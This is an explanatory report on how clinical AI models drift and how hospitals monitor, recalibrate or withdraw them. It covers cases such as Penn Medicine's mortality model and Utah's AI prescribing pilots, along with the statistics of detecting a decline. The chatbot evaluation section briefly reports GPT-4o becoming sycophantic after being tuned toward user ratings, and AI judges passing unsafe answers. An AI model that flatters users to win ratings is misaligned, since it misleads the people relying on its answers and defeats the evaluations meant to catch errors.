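Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, uses an AI model to estimate which cancer patients are likely to die in the coming months. A high score prompts the oncologist to talk with the patient about their wishes for treatment and the end of life. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022) found that the model identified far fewer high-risk patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that this drop persisted.

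The researchers suggest that patients had fewer laboratory tests, which left the model with less information. This is drift rather than malfunction, because the data feed correctly showed that the tests had not taken place. The meaning of a missing blood test may also have changed. Before the pandemic it might have suggested that a patient was fairly well, but in 2020 a very ill patient might have skipped the test to avoid the hospital.

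The number of flagged patients fell even though calibration and overall discrimination (the model's ability to rank patients by risk, measured by AUC) did not markedly decline. A small change in scores can have a large effect near a threshold. If the threshold is 10%, a patient who would score 11% with a recent blood test and 9% without one is flagged only if they have had the test. A two-point change in some patients' scores would hardly affect measures that cover everyone, so a hospital that checked only AUC and average calibration could have concluded that nothing was wrong.

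In KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, Ravi Parikh, the study's lead author, said the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation with a patient who needed one. These conversations might have spared some patients unnecessary chemotherapy. The article also states that the model got 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. This is hard to reconcile with the study's findings on discrimination, and the figure more likely describes the fall in the share of patients flagged.

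Penn Medicine found the decline through a routine check, so it did better than hospitals that never check. The case is the clearest documented example of drift affecting care, but the evidence that it harmed patients is much weaker. Parikh estimated the number of missed prompts, but some oncologists would have raised the subject without one, and some patients would have wanted more chemotherapy even after a careful discussion. To show harm, researchers would have to compare the treatment of patients who lost a prompt with that of similar patients who received one.

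### Home care hours in Arkansas

In January 2016 Arkansas began using a formula to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive through Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Nurses had previously set the hours, as Associated Press (2018) reports, and the change affected about 8,000 people. The formula grouped them by their diagnoses and their answers to questions about their needs. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018), most could receive no more than 40 hours a week.

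The problem was obvious because people lost hours of help as soon as the state reassessed them. Seven of them sued in January 2017. Their hours had fallen by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of the state supreme court's ruling in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A cut of that size would reduce eight hours of help a day to about four and a half. The seven described going without food, remaining in soiled clothing, missing treatments, facing a greater risk of falls and seeing their medical conditions worsen, according to the legal research service Midpage.

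The evidence that the formula changed care is stronger here than in any other case, because the formula set the hours itself and no nurse could overrule it. The injuries are also plausible results of losing help with eating, washing and moving. But the plaintiffs reported these injuries themselves, and people who sue are likely to be among those harmed most, so the 43% figure can't be applied to all 8,000 recipients.

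Drift does not explain the cuts, because they began when the state first used the formula. Whether the formula underperformed depends on how many hours people needed, which the courts did not decide. In November 2017 the supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs. In May 2018 a judge banned the formula because the state had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that the federal agency that oversees Medicaid told Arkansas it could not go back to relying on nurses' judgement, which the agency considered subjective. Even if nurses were inconsistent, that would not show that the formula's lower figures were right.

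### AI in the operating room

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its supplier, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added AI. A Reuters investigation, republished in full by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found that the FDA received eight incident reports in roughly the three years before the change and at least 100 in the four years after it.

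At least ten of the later reports involved injuries, most of which allegedly occurred after TruDi gave the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. One patient leaked fluid from around the brain, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued, and one suit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

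The reports imply a roughly ninefold rise in the yearly rate, but this doesn't account for how many operations used the system. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, the risk per operation would be unchanged. Surgeons can also damage an artery without any navigation error, and the same surgeon performed both operations that led to strokes, so these two cases are not independent evidence about the device. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims. If the AI did misplace instruments, this would be underperformance or malfunction, and nothing in the reports suggests that the system had worked well and then got worse.

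According to Tuoi Tre News, Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Such reports can overstate or understate problems. At least 16 claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed an abnormal rhythm or pause. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed only one, but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in the others.

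### Why proven injuries from drift are scarce

Philips and TPP could work out which patients their faults had affected because the correct version of the software still existed or was easy to restore. They ran the old records through it and compared the results. This does not work for drift, because the model has not changed and running it again gives the same outdated score.

Knowing that a model has declined is also little help in establishing whether the decline harmed a particular patient. At the 10,000-patient hospital, the fall in sensitivity doubled the number of missed patients, so there is about a one in two chance that the model would have missed any given one of them before the decline. An investigator would also have to show that staff would have acted on an alert and that earlier treatment would have helped. Studies that measure a model's accuracy rarely attempt this. The Michigan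 study of Epic's first sepsis model, for example, counted missed cases but not injuries, and the evidence on Tessa and GPT-4o shows harmful replies but not how many people they hurt.

Incident reporting rules are another obstacle. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, explain why drift does not fit this system. Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The model may have been right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if only 30 of 100 patients given an 80% chance have the disease, the model is badly miscalibrated. This error can be seen only across a group of patients, but the FDA collects reports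 about single events.

Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on a dataset of 823 AI devices. Nearly two thirds concerned just two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Their makers may have reported more diligently, so these were not necessarily the most dangerous devices. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date.

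Even the most serious entries were unreliable. Only two reports recorded a death, both in users of the glucose monitor, and neither linked the death to the device. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later developed severe chest pain. The manufacturer reported an injury, but its investigation found that a human analyst had made the mistake. The database can therefore include harm that a device did not cause. It can also miss harm, because doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it without reporting anything.

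Problems with incident reports affect medical devices generally, not just AI. MedTech Dive describes a study of about 4.4 million device reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% on time and 9.1% more than 180 days after the event, while 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. A newer study covers reports in which companies summarise several events at once. Of these, 57% described an adverse event with no identified problem in the device or its use, according to *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026). Another 11% were wrongly marked as covering a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

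Many models are also missing from these figures because they never went through FDA authorisation. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model, for example, years before the FDA first cleared a continuous AI sepsis monitor. Studies that start from the FDA's list leave out such tools, even though much of the best evidence on drift comes from hospital risk scores.

### What recalls add

Companies can recall a device without proof that it hurt anyone, so recalls can expose faults that incident reports miss. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within 458 days of authorisation. The researchers also searched the FDA's incident database and safety notices from 18 European countries, but found nothing in either source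 for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They may have missed reports that used a different product name, but the result suggests that incident reports give little warning of many faults.

Of the devices with a clinical performance study, 2.6% were recalled, compared with 7.8% of those without one. The difference shrank after adjustment for other device characteristics and could then have been due to chance, so it is weak evidence that testing catches faults before launch. Recalls are also a poor measure of drift, because a model that slowly loses accuracy may have no single defect for a company to correct. Twenty-nine of the 43 recalled devices combined software with equipment, and the most frequently reported problems with recalled devices concerned how people used them.

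Comparisons between AI devices and other medical devices give mixed results. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for devices without AI. A study cited by Reuters found that 43% of recalls of AI devices came within a year of authorisation, about twice the figure for all devices authorised under similar rules. Both results may partly reflect how new many AI devices are. The number on the FDA's list has doubled since 2022, and a device that has been on sale for only two years has had little time to be recalled, so any recall must have come early.

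### Is harm rare, or is it hard to see?

Serious harm from any one output is probably rare, because several things must all happen before an error injures someone. Most of the QRISK2 errors were too small to change treatment, and doctors could order thyroid and lead tests without a reminder. If AI devices were injuring large numbers of people in obvious ways, even a poor reporting system would probably have recorded more than two doubtful deaths among 943 reports.

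Harm that looks like ordinary illness is another matter. Suppose that models decline at 100 hospitals and that each decline harms three people, as in the earlier illustrative calculation. Suppose also that staff recognise the model's part in 5% of these cases and report half of those:

300 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 7.5 reports

At these invented rates, which could be far off, the FDA would receive seven or eight reports about 300 injuries. It would receive the same number if only seven or eight people had been harmed and staff had reported every case. Nobody can tell the two situations apart from the number of reports without knowing what share of injuries staff recognise and report.

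The evidence therefore better supports the second reading as a description of the reporting system, but it does not show that hidden harm is common. The documented cases suggest how hidden harm could build up. Two faults at one well-resourced hospital suppressed an estimated 186,000 alerts, and the researchers learned of the first only because a demonstration went wrong. Drift has probably harmed some patients, most likely through missed or late care spread thinly across many hospitals, but nobody has the data to say how many.

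Better incident forms would not fill this gap, because people cannot report a missing alert they don't know about. An editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) calls instead for active surveillance of medical devices using data from routine care. For a support model, this would mean regularly comparing its output with the outcomes of all the patients it assessed, including those it never flagged.

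## How to monitor a model in use

The most direct way to check a model's accuracy is to compare its output with what happened to patients, but those outcomes can take years to arrive. In the meantime, a hospital can monitor several measures that are available sooner. The table lists them from the fastest to the most informative.

| What to watch | How soon | Failures it catches | Failures it misses |
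|---|---|---|---|
| Whether data arrive and outputs reach staff | Minutes to a day | Outages, broken feeds, alerts that never appear | Wrong data that look normal, and changes in patients or medicine |
| Inputs | Days to weeks | New codes, missing tests, new equipment, a different mix of patients | A change in what the same data mean |
| Scores and alert rates | Days to weeks | Any fault or shift that moves many scores | Errors that cancel out or affect few patients |
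| Staff overrides | Days to weeks | False alarms that staff recognise | Missed patients, and wrong alerts that staff believe |
| Accuracy | Days to years | A loss of accuracy from any cause | Small declines, and declines in small groups |
| Patients' health | Months to years | Harm from the whole process, including how staff respond | Harm spread too thinly to stand out from chance |

### Counting what goes in and comes out

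Engineers can count a model's inputs and outputs without knowing any patient's outcome, but they will find a fault only if they count at the step, or among the patients, that it affects. The number of dangerous rhythms that Philips's software detected would have looked normal, but counting those that reached a technician could have exposed the fault within days. In Boston, the total number of amiodarone reminders fell only modestly, but a separate count for patients who started the drug after its code changed would have been zero.

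A hospital can also create a fictional patient whose data should trigger an alert, and check every day that the alert appears on the ward's screen. This tests every step from the record to the screen, but only for one kind of patient.

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota monitors Control Tower, a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. The model has 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day. Four team members take month-long turns checking it every Monday and Thursday, which usually takes five to ten minutes. They look at the number of scores each day, the spread of those scores, the values of every input and the share of values missing. The monitoring platform compares the last two weeks with the model's training data.

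These checks caught a fault much like the one in Boston. The hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for troponin tests, which the model did not recognise, so the number of tests seemed to be falling gradually. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the old input. Most of the other errors in the team's log were failures of databases, servers or connections.

The checks still depend on human judgement. If the platform tests 126 inputs at the 5% level, about six will look abnormal by chance. One team member might ignore a shift that another considers urgent, so the team discusses shifts by email and gives priority to the inputs that influence the score most. Clinical staff get a yellow message to use the scores at their discretion if the scores are a day old, and a red message not to use the tool if an input is missing altogether.

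The team has no ongoing record of outcomes to compare with the scores, so it can only infer a loss of accuracy from changes in the scores and inputs. If patients with the same data came to have a different risk, Control Tower could become less accurate while every chart looked normal.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

With many inputs, looking at each one separately can miss a change in how they combine. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, used a test that considers all the inputs together and needs no outcomes from recent patients. They applied it to the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto, in a simulation of a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. The test works as follows:

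1. Choose a reference group of patients from a period when the model worked well, and a group of recent patients.
2. Run both groups through a model that condenses each patient's data into a prediction.
3. Measure how similar the predictions are within each group and between the groups.
4. Check whether the difference between the groups is larger than chance would produce.

The measure in the third step is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

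MMD² = average similarity within the reference group + average similarity within the recent group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If the two groups are alike, patients resemble those in the other group as much as those in their own, and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 within one group, 0.58 within the other and 0.50 between them, the result is 0.60 + 0.58 − (2 × 0.50) = 0.18.

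Shuffling the patients shows whether a value of 0.18 is unusual. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-rays, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) pooled 200 reference images with 200 new ones. They then divided the images at random into two groups of 200 and recalculated the measure, repeating this 999 times. If no shuffled result is as large as the real one, the probability of getting a result that large by chance is about 1 in 1,000.

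The Toronto test detected differences between age groups, between academic and community hospitals, and between patients from nursing homes and other patients. It also detected shifts at one hospital when doctors changed how often they ordered blood tests for BNP, a sign of heart failure, and D-dimer, a sign of blood clots. These shifts worsened the model's performance. Its AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease and, after the BNP change, by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The paper's margins of error come from training the model five times, so they may understate the uncertainty for groups with few patients.

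The detector detected no shift when two of the hospitals upgraded to the more sensitive troponin test in 2015, an upgrade that Finlayson and colleagues had used as an example of drift. Troponin may have mattered little for predicting death among these patients. Or the results may have come to mean something different, which a test of inputs cannot detect.

The length of the period tested also matters. The researchers found no shift when they compared the COVID-19 months as a whole with earlier data, but they did find one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they tested 14 days at a time. Short windows catch brief changes but require more tests, and a daily test at the 1% significance level will give about four false alarms a year.

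### A change in inputs may do no harm

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) shows that the size of a change in a model's inputs can be a poor predictor of lost accuracy. Guan and Zhou tested a model that looks for tumours in images of tissue. They compared reference images from three hospitals with the same type of scanner to images from two hospitals that each used a different scanner.

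| | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Input change by MMD, relative to normal variation | About 25 times | About 25 times |
| Input change by another measure (Mahalanobis distance) | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in AUC | Fell by about 0.25 | Rose by 0.03–0.05 |
| Change in the model's confidence | Fell by 0.05–0.06 | Rose by 0.09–0.12 |

An alarm based on inputs would have gone off at both hospitals, and by one measure the inputs had changed more at the hospital where the model did slightly better. The model's confidence was a better guide to its performance. Guan and Zhou measured confidence as 2 × the average of |p − 0.5|, where p is the predicted probability of a tumour. This is 0 if the model gives every image a 50% chance of showing a tumour, and 1 if it is certain about every image.

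Two hospitals are too few to establish that confidence is a reliable warning. The researchers divided each hospital's images into 20 batches, but batches from the same scanner are not independent evidence. Confidence might also rise while accuracy fell, for example if a new scanner made healthy tissue look exactly like a tumour.

Many input alarms are harmless because they respond to changes that do not affect the model's output. In the chest X-ray study, Badea and colleagues altered images in 30 ways, such as by adding blur or changing the contrast. A monitor that watched the models' internal summary of each image raised an alarm in 97% of tests, while one that watched the outputs did so in 52%. The researchers then altered the internal summaries in ways that did not change the outputs, and the first monitor raised an alarm every time. Both models had performed too poorly on the original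 images to meet the study's own standard, so the exact percentages may not apply to a good clinical model.

A model can keep its average accuracy through a large shift in the data. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged and concluded that performance alone is a poor guide to whether the data have changed. Even if accuracy holds, a hospital may still want to know that its patients now have a new disease.

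An input alarm also doesn't show why the inputs changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, by Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a music streaming service, where recorded listening may drop because customers have lost interest or because a fault has disconnected them from their listening history. The data look the same in both cases, but only the customers who have lost interest are about to cancel. A standard method for estimating a model's accuracy without outcomes was nearly right when customers had lost interest but much less accurate when there was a fault, because it assumed that the customers had changed. A hospital has the same problem when the number of blood pressure readings suddenly falls, and someone has to ask the ward why.

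### What alerts and overrides reveal

Alert rates are easy to track, but they can mislead. At the hospital with 10,000 patients, alerts fell more when the illness became half as common than when the model began to miss twice as many patients. Alert rates can still show problems that accuracy measures don't, such as the drop in flagged patients at Penn Medicine.

Overrides show which alerts staff consider wrong, and a sustained fall in the share of alerts they confirm would be visible within weeks. But staff who trust a model may confirm its mistakes, and overrides don't reveal cases where the model should have raised an alert but didn't.

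A hospital can partly fill this gap by reviewing every patient who is moved to intensive care unexpectedly without an earlier alert. These reviews give a count of misses without waiting for final diagnoses. They leave out patients whom the model missed but staff rescued in time, so the count will be too low if staff are doing well.

### How many patients a test needs

Once outcomes are known, the hospital can measure accuracy itself, and the limit becomes the number of cases. Suppose it wants to find out whether sensitivity has fallen from p₀ to p₁. The number of people with the condition whose results it must check is roughly

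n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when sensitivity has not fallen (a one-sided 5% level), and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of the chosen size (80% power). For a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, the calculation is (0.658 + 0.386)² / 0.01, or about 109 cases.

| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Patients needed if 5% have the condition | Patients needed if 1% have it |
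|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 29 | 580 | 2,900 |
| 80% to 70% | 109 | 2,180 | 10,900 |
| 80% to 75% | 419 | 8,380 | 41,900 |

A hospital that sees 10,000 patients a year, 500 of whom have the condition, can detect a fall to 70% in under three months. A hospital a tenth of that size would need more than two years. If only 1% of its patients had the condition, it would need about 11 years, and the model would probably have been replaced by then.

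*TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to evaluate clinical AI, recommends monitoring vulnerable groups separately, but a decline takes longer to confirm in a small group because it has fewer cases. At the larger hospital, a group that makes up a tenth of patients has about 50 cases a year, so confirming a fall to 70% would take over two years. Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. If the hospital tests 20 groups at the 5% level, it should expect one alarm even if nothing has changed.

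The false positive rate is easier to measure because most patients don't have the condition. The hospital needs only about 1,550 patients to detect a rise from 10% to 12%. It can therefore detect this rise sooner than a ten-point fall in sensitivity, even though the fall is more dangerous.

The 109 cases must include the people the model missed, and someone has to find them. If doctors record every case anyway, this takes little extra work. If staff have to search the records of unflagged patients, they need to read about 710 to have the same 80% chance of noticing a fall in sensitivity to 60%, which doubles the misses. Small hospitals can pool their cases, but the pooled figure could hide a decline at one of them. For rare conditions, a hospital may have to rely mostly on the faster checks and on careful review of individual misses.

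Patients' health outcomes are even harder to use as a warning. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 patients die in a typical year. Chance alone would move that number by about 14 in either direction, so even if all three people harmed in the earlier illustrative calculation died, the increase would be too small to detect in the death rate. Health outcomes are more useful for judging a model in a planned comparison than for noticing that it has started to get worse.

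### A running total of misses

A hospital that tests a model's sensitivity after every 109 cases may learn of a sudden collapse months late. A control chart can give an earlier warning because staff update it as results come in. Factories and hospitals already use these charts to separate ordinary variation from a real change, and Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) recommend them in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*.

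One type of control chart is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. In a simple version for a model with a normal sensitivity of 80%, the total starts at zero. Each time doctors confirm a case, staff add 2 if the model missed it and subtract 1 if the model caught it. The total never goes below zero, and staff investigate if it reaches 10. If the first five cases are caught, missed, missed, caught and missed, the total goes 0, 2, 4, 3, 5.

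If the model misses 20% of cases, the total falls by an average of 0.4 per case (0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1), so it stays near zero most of the time. If the model misses 40%, the total rises by an average of 0.2 per case and eventually reaches 10. The total can't go below zero, because otherwise a long good period could push it so low that it would hide a later decline.

| Sensitivity | Average number of cases before an alarm | Time at 500 cases a year |
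|---|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | About 660 | 16 months |
| 70% | About 90 | Two months |
| 60% | About 32 | Just over three weeks |

Staff can detect a decline sooner if they accept more false alarms. If they investigate at a threshold of 8 instead of 10, they will detect a fall to 60% after about 23 cases, but they will also get a false alarm about every 250 cases.

The chart works only if the hospital knows the model's normal miss rate, which requires a local test at launch. The chart can show that misses have increased, but not whether the model got worse or the cases got harder. Treatment prompted by alerts can also make a good model look inaccurate.

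### A year of blood cultures

*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool over time* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) used control charts to track a model's performance in two emergency departments in Amsterdam from October 2021 to September 2022. The model predicts whether a blood culture will grow bacteria, so that doctors can avoid ordering cultures for patients at low risk. Doctors did not see the predictions it made during the study, which covered 3,035 visits.

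The researchers plotted each month's results, and the change from the month before, against limits based on normal variation. They found no drift in the model's performance, even though the share of patients admitted to hospital moved outside its limits and 328 patients had COVID-19, which was absent from the model's training data. The average AUC was 0.78, in line with earlier tests, and every month's figure stayed within the limits.

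The monthly charts could have missed a moderate decline. Only about 34 cultures a month were positive, so chance alone would typically move the monthly AUC by about 0.05. The monthly figures ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 without crossing a limit. If the true AUC had dropped to 0.70, it could have stayed there for months before the chart raised an alarm. The average for the whole year is stronger evidence that the model worked well, because it uses all the cases.

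Blood cultures are also unusually easy to monitor, since the laboratory reports a result within days. That advantage would shrink once doctors began to follow the model, because they would stop ordering cultures for patients with low scores and nobody would find out which of those patients had bacteria in their blood. To keep measuring missed cases, the hospital would have to keep taking cultures from some low-risk patients.

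### Checking chatbots with fixed cases and fresh ones

A chatbot usually answers in a paragraph, and many different paragraphs can be correct. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, propose combining fixed tests, automated grading and expert review. They argue that user complaints are unlikely to reveal enough problems after release, partly because people change what they ask as they get used to a model.

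Fixed test cases are the quickest check. An operator sends the chatbot the same set of messages, such as a description of chest pain, after every update and at regular intervals, and compares the answers. But the cases become less representative as users' questions change. A supplier may also train a new version on them, so that it does well on the test without being better in general.

Clinicians need to read new conversations. Some should be a random sample that includes conversations no one has complained about, because that is where unnoticed errors would be. Others can be chosen because they cover high-risk subjects such as suicide. The operator should report the two groups separately, since the errors in high-risk conversations don't show how common errors are overall.

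The difficulty is volume. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, note that one supplier's software drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week. Many developers now use an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. A judge can read every conversation, but its grades can be badly wrong:

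- In one evaluation of advice on children's care, judges passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.
- When researchers removed a fact from a clinical note, eight judge designs could tell the altered note from the original little better than chance.
- In another study, a change to the judge's instructions alone raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

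A high rate of agreement with clinicians can hide these failures. If clinicians rate 5 of 100 notes unsafe and the judge passes all 100, it agrees with them on 95% of the notes but misses every unsafe one. Operators need to know a judge's sensitivity, as they do for a sepsis model. Of 49 healthcare studies that used judges, 13 had no human expert check the grades.

A judge can also drift, for example when its supplier updates the model behind it. If clinicians start to disagree with a judge more often, the cause could be the judge, the chatbot or the users. To find out, the operator can run the judge again on a stored set of answers that clinicians have already graded. If its grades differ from before, the judge has changed. If they don't, the operator can send the fixed test messages to the chatbot again and have clinicians grade the replies. If the replies are as good as before, the most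 likely cause is that users are asking new kinds of questions.

Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest using a CUSUM chart to track disagreements between the judge and clinicians. They present their recommendations as proposals, and nobody seems to have tested this one on a live system. Their warning about using judges to choose between versions has more support. If a team keeps whichever version the judge scores highest, it will tend to keep errors that the judge misses, and the scores may rise while the answers get worse. Something similar happened with the changes that made GPT-4o sycophantic, except that users' ratings took the place of the judge's scores.

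### How much Utah's first 500 patients can show

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. Physicians review its work in three stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). They approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, they review the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

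Suppose the physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients. If the AI made errors for 3% of patients, the chance of finding none would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The result therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3%.

| Patients reviewed without an error | Error rates ruled out | Chance of seeing at least one error if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
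| 100 | Above 3% | 10% |
| 500 | Above 0.6% | 39% |

An error rate just below 3% would mean nearly 30 wrong decisions per 1,000 patients. This may be tolerable for mild creams, and the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The same evidence would be far too weak to support letting an AI choose a drug that could kill someone.

The figures are less reassuring for patients with uncommon conditions. If 1 patient in 50 has a condition that makes a common acne treatment unsuitable, the first 100 patients will include about two of them. Getting both decisions right would rule out only error rates above 78% for such patients. Even if the AI made the right decision in all of the ten or so cases among the first 500 patients, it could still be wrong for a quarter of patients with the condition. Reviewers could learn more by testing the AI on invented patients with uncommon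 conditions before it treats real ones.

These calculations assume that physicians recognise every error. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may be inclined to agree with it, as the radiologists in the mammography experiment were, so for some patients the physician could choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. Some mistakes will appear only later, when a cream irritates the skin or the rash turns out not to be acne, so reviewers also need to follow up with patients.

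The first two stages test the AI at launch, and only the weekly sample can detect a later decline. How quickly it does so depends heavily on the sample's size. If an update raised the error rate from 1% to 5%, a sample of 20 patients a week would contain about one error a week instead of one every five weeks, and reviewers would probably notice within a month or two. A sample of five would contain only about one error a month. The first 500 reviews would be weak evidence about the updated version, so restarting the count after any major update would be safer.

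Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, starts with stricter checks. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and later a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Finding no errors in the first 250 rules out error rates above 1.2% for that class, and the later sample grows with the number of patients because it is a percentage. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board, adds that the AI must show consistent safety before the first stage can end. That is a better rule than a count alone, provided the state decides in advance how many errors would be too many.

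The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company sets a 12-month term for the acne pilot. It lets the company share anonymised patient data with the state and approved outside auditors for statistical checks. Auditors could use these data to compare error rates before and after each update, and to count how many patients with unusual conditions the AI has treated.

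## Recalibrating, retraining or withdrawing a model

When monitoring suggests that a model has got worse, the hospital has to respond before it knows why. The model goes on scoring patients while engineers look for the cause. A careful response has five steps:

1. Protect the patients whom the model is scoring now.
2. Find the cause.
3. Choose the smallest change that would fix it.
4. Test the change on patients whose records played no part in making it.
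5. Release it in stages, and keep the old version ready in case the new one does worse.

Once the hospital knows the cause, it can also start to look for people whom past errors affected.

### Deciding how urgently to act

Hospitals can sometimes protect patients without switching the model off. Kolla and colleagues recommend that hospitals alert staff in real time when a change in a model's performance is expected to do harm. A warning works well if the scores are too high, because doctors can allow for that. It helps less if the model is failing to flag patients it should, since staff cannot tell which unflagged patients need a second look. The hospital may then have to lower the threshold for flagging or ask nurses to check more patients themselves.

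*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) offers guidance on how urgently to respond to drift. It reports the consensus of an expert group that the MHRA hosted. The lead author works at the MHRA and Brunel University London. The group judges drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. Impact includes clinical harm, unfairness to particular groups, legal duties and extra work for staff.

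A sudden, large change in a model that diagnoses or triages patients may call for suspending the model, investigating urgently or notifying the authorities. For a small, gradual change in a screening model, closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough. The group advises setting two limits in advance, one that triggers a warning and one that triggers action. It gives no figures, because the loss a hospital can tolerate depends on what the model is for.

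Large drifts can develop slowly, as EuroSCORE's decline shows. The harm depends on the size and direction of the error, and the speed of the drift mainly determines how long a hospital has to respond. The framework rests on expert judgement, and the paper reports no trial of it.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, compare correcting a model without knowing what went wrong to treating a patient without a diagnosis. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest checking whether performance has really fallen, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and finally whether the definition of the outcome has. Checking the data feed before any of these makes sense, because it can take minutes, while measuring performance can take months.

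Several causes can worsen a model's performance at once, and the expert group accepts that nobody can yet reliably work out how much each contributes. A hospital may have to fix the fault it can confirm, then measure performance again to see whether a problem remains.

| Cause | Smallest change likely to work |
|---|---|
| A broken feed or an unrecognised code | Repair the feed and leave the model alone |
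| New equipment that raises or lowers every score | Set a separate threshold for that equipment |
| An outcome that has become more or less common | Recalibrate the intercept |
| Predictions that have become too extreme | Recalibrate the intercept and slope |
| Inputs that now mean something different | Retrain the model |
| Important information that the model does not receive | Add inputs or replace the model |
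| Poor ranking that local tuning does not improve | Replace or withdraw the model |
| Successful treatment that makes correct alerts look false | Keep the model and change how the hospital measures it |

*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review of 70 guidance papers, lists the usual ways to update a model: recalibrating it, re-estimating the weights of individual inputs, and adding new inputs. Larger updates need more data. Recalibration may be enough if the model still ranks patients well, according to *Learning from drops*, a 2026 review of cancer tests that use blood and other fluids.

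Hospitals can prevent some failures. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) recommends that a team of clinical and technical staff look out for planned software upgrades and new guidelines. Such a team could link a new drug code to a model before the old code disappears. The thyroid reminders in Boston failed for over three years because nobody had linked the new code.

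### How recalibration works

Recalibration puts the model's prediction through a simple formula:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

The logit of a risk p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. The intercept a raises or lowers every patient's risk. A slope b above 1 spreads the predictions out, and a slope below 1 draws them together. Analysts find a and b by fitting the formula to recent patients whose outcomes they know.

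Suppose an illness has become rarer, the model's predictions have become too extreme, and the analysts find a = −0.7 and b = 0.7. A patient with an old risk of 20% has odds of 0.25 and a logit of −1.39. The new logit is −0.7 + 0.7 × (−1.39) = −1.67, which corresponds to a risk of about 16%.

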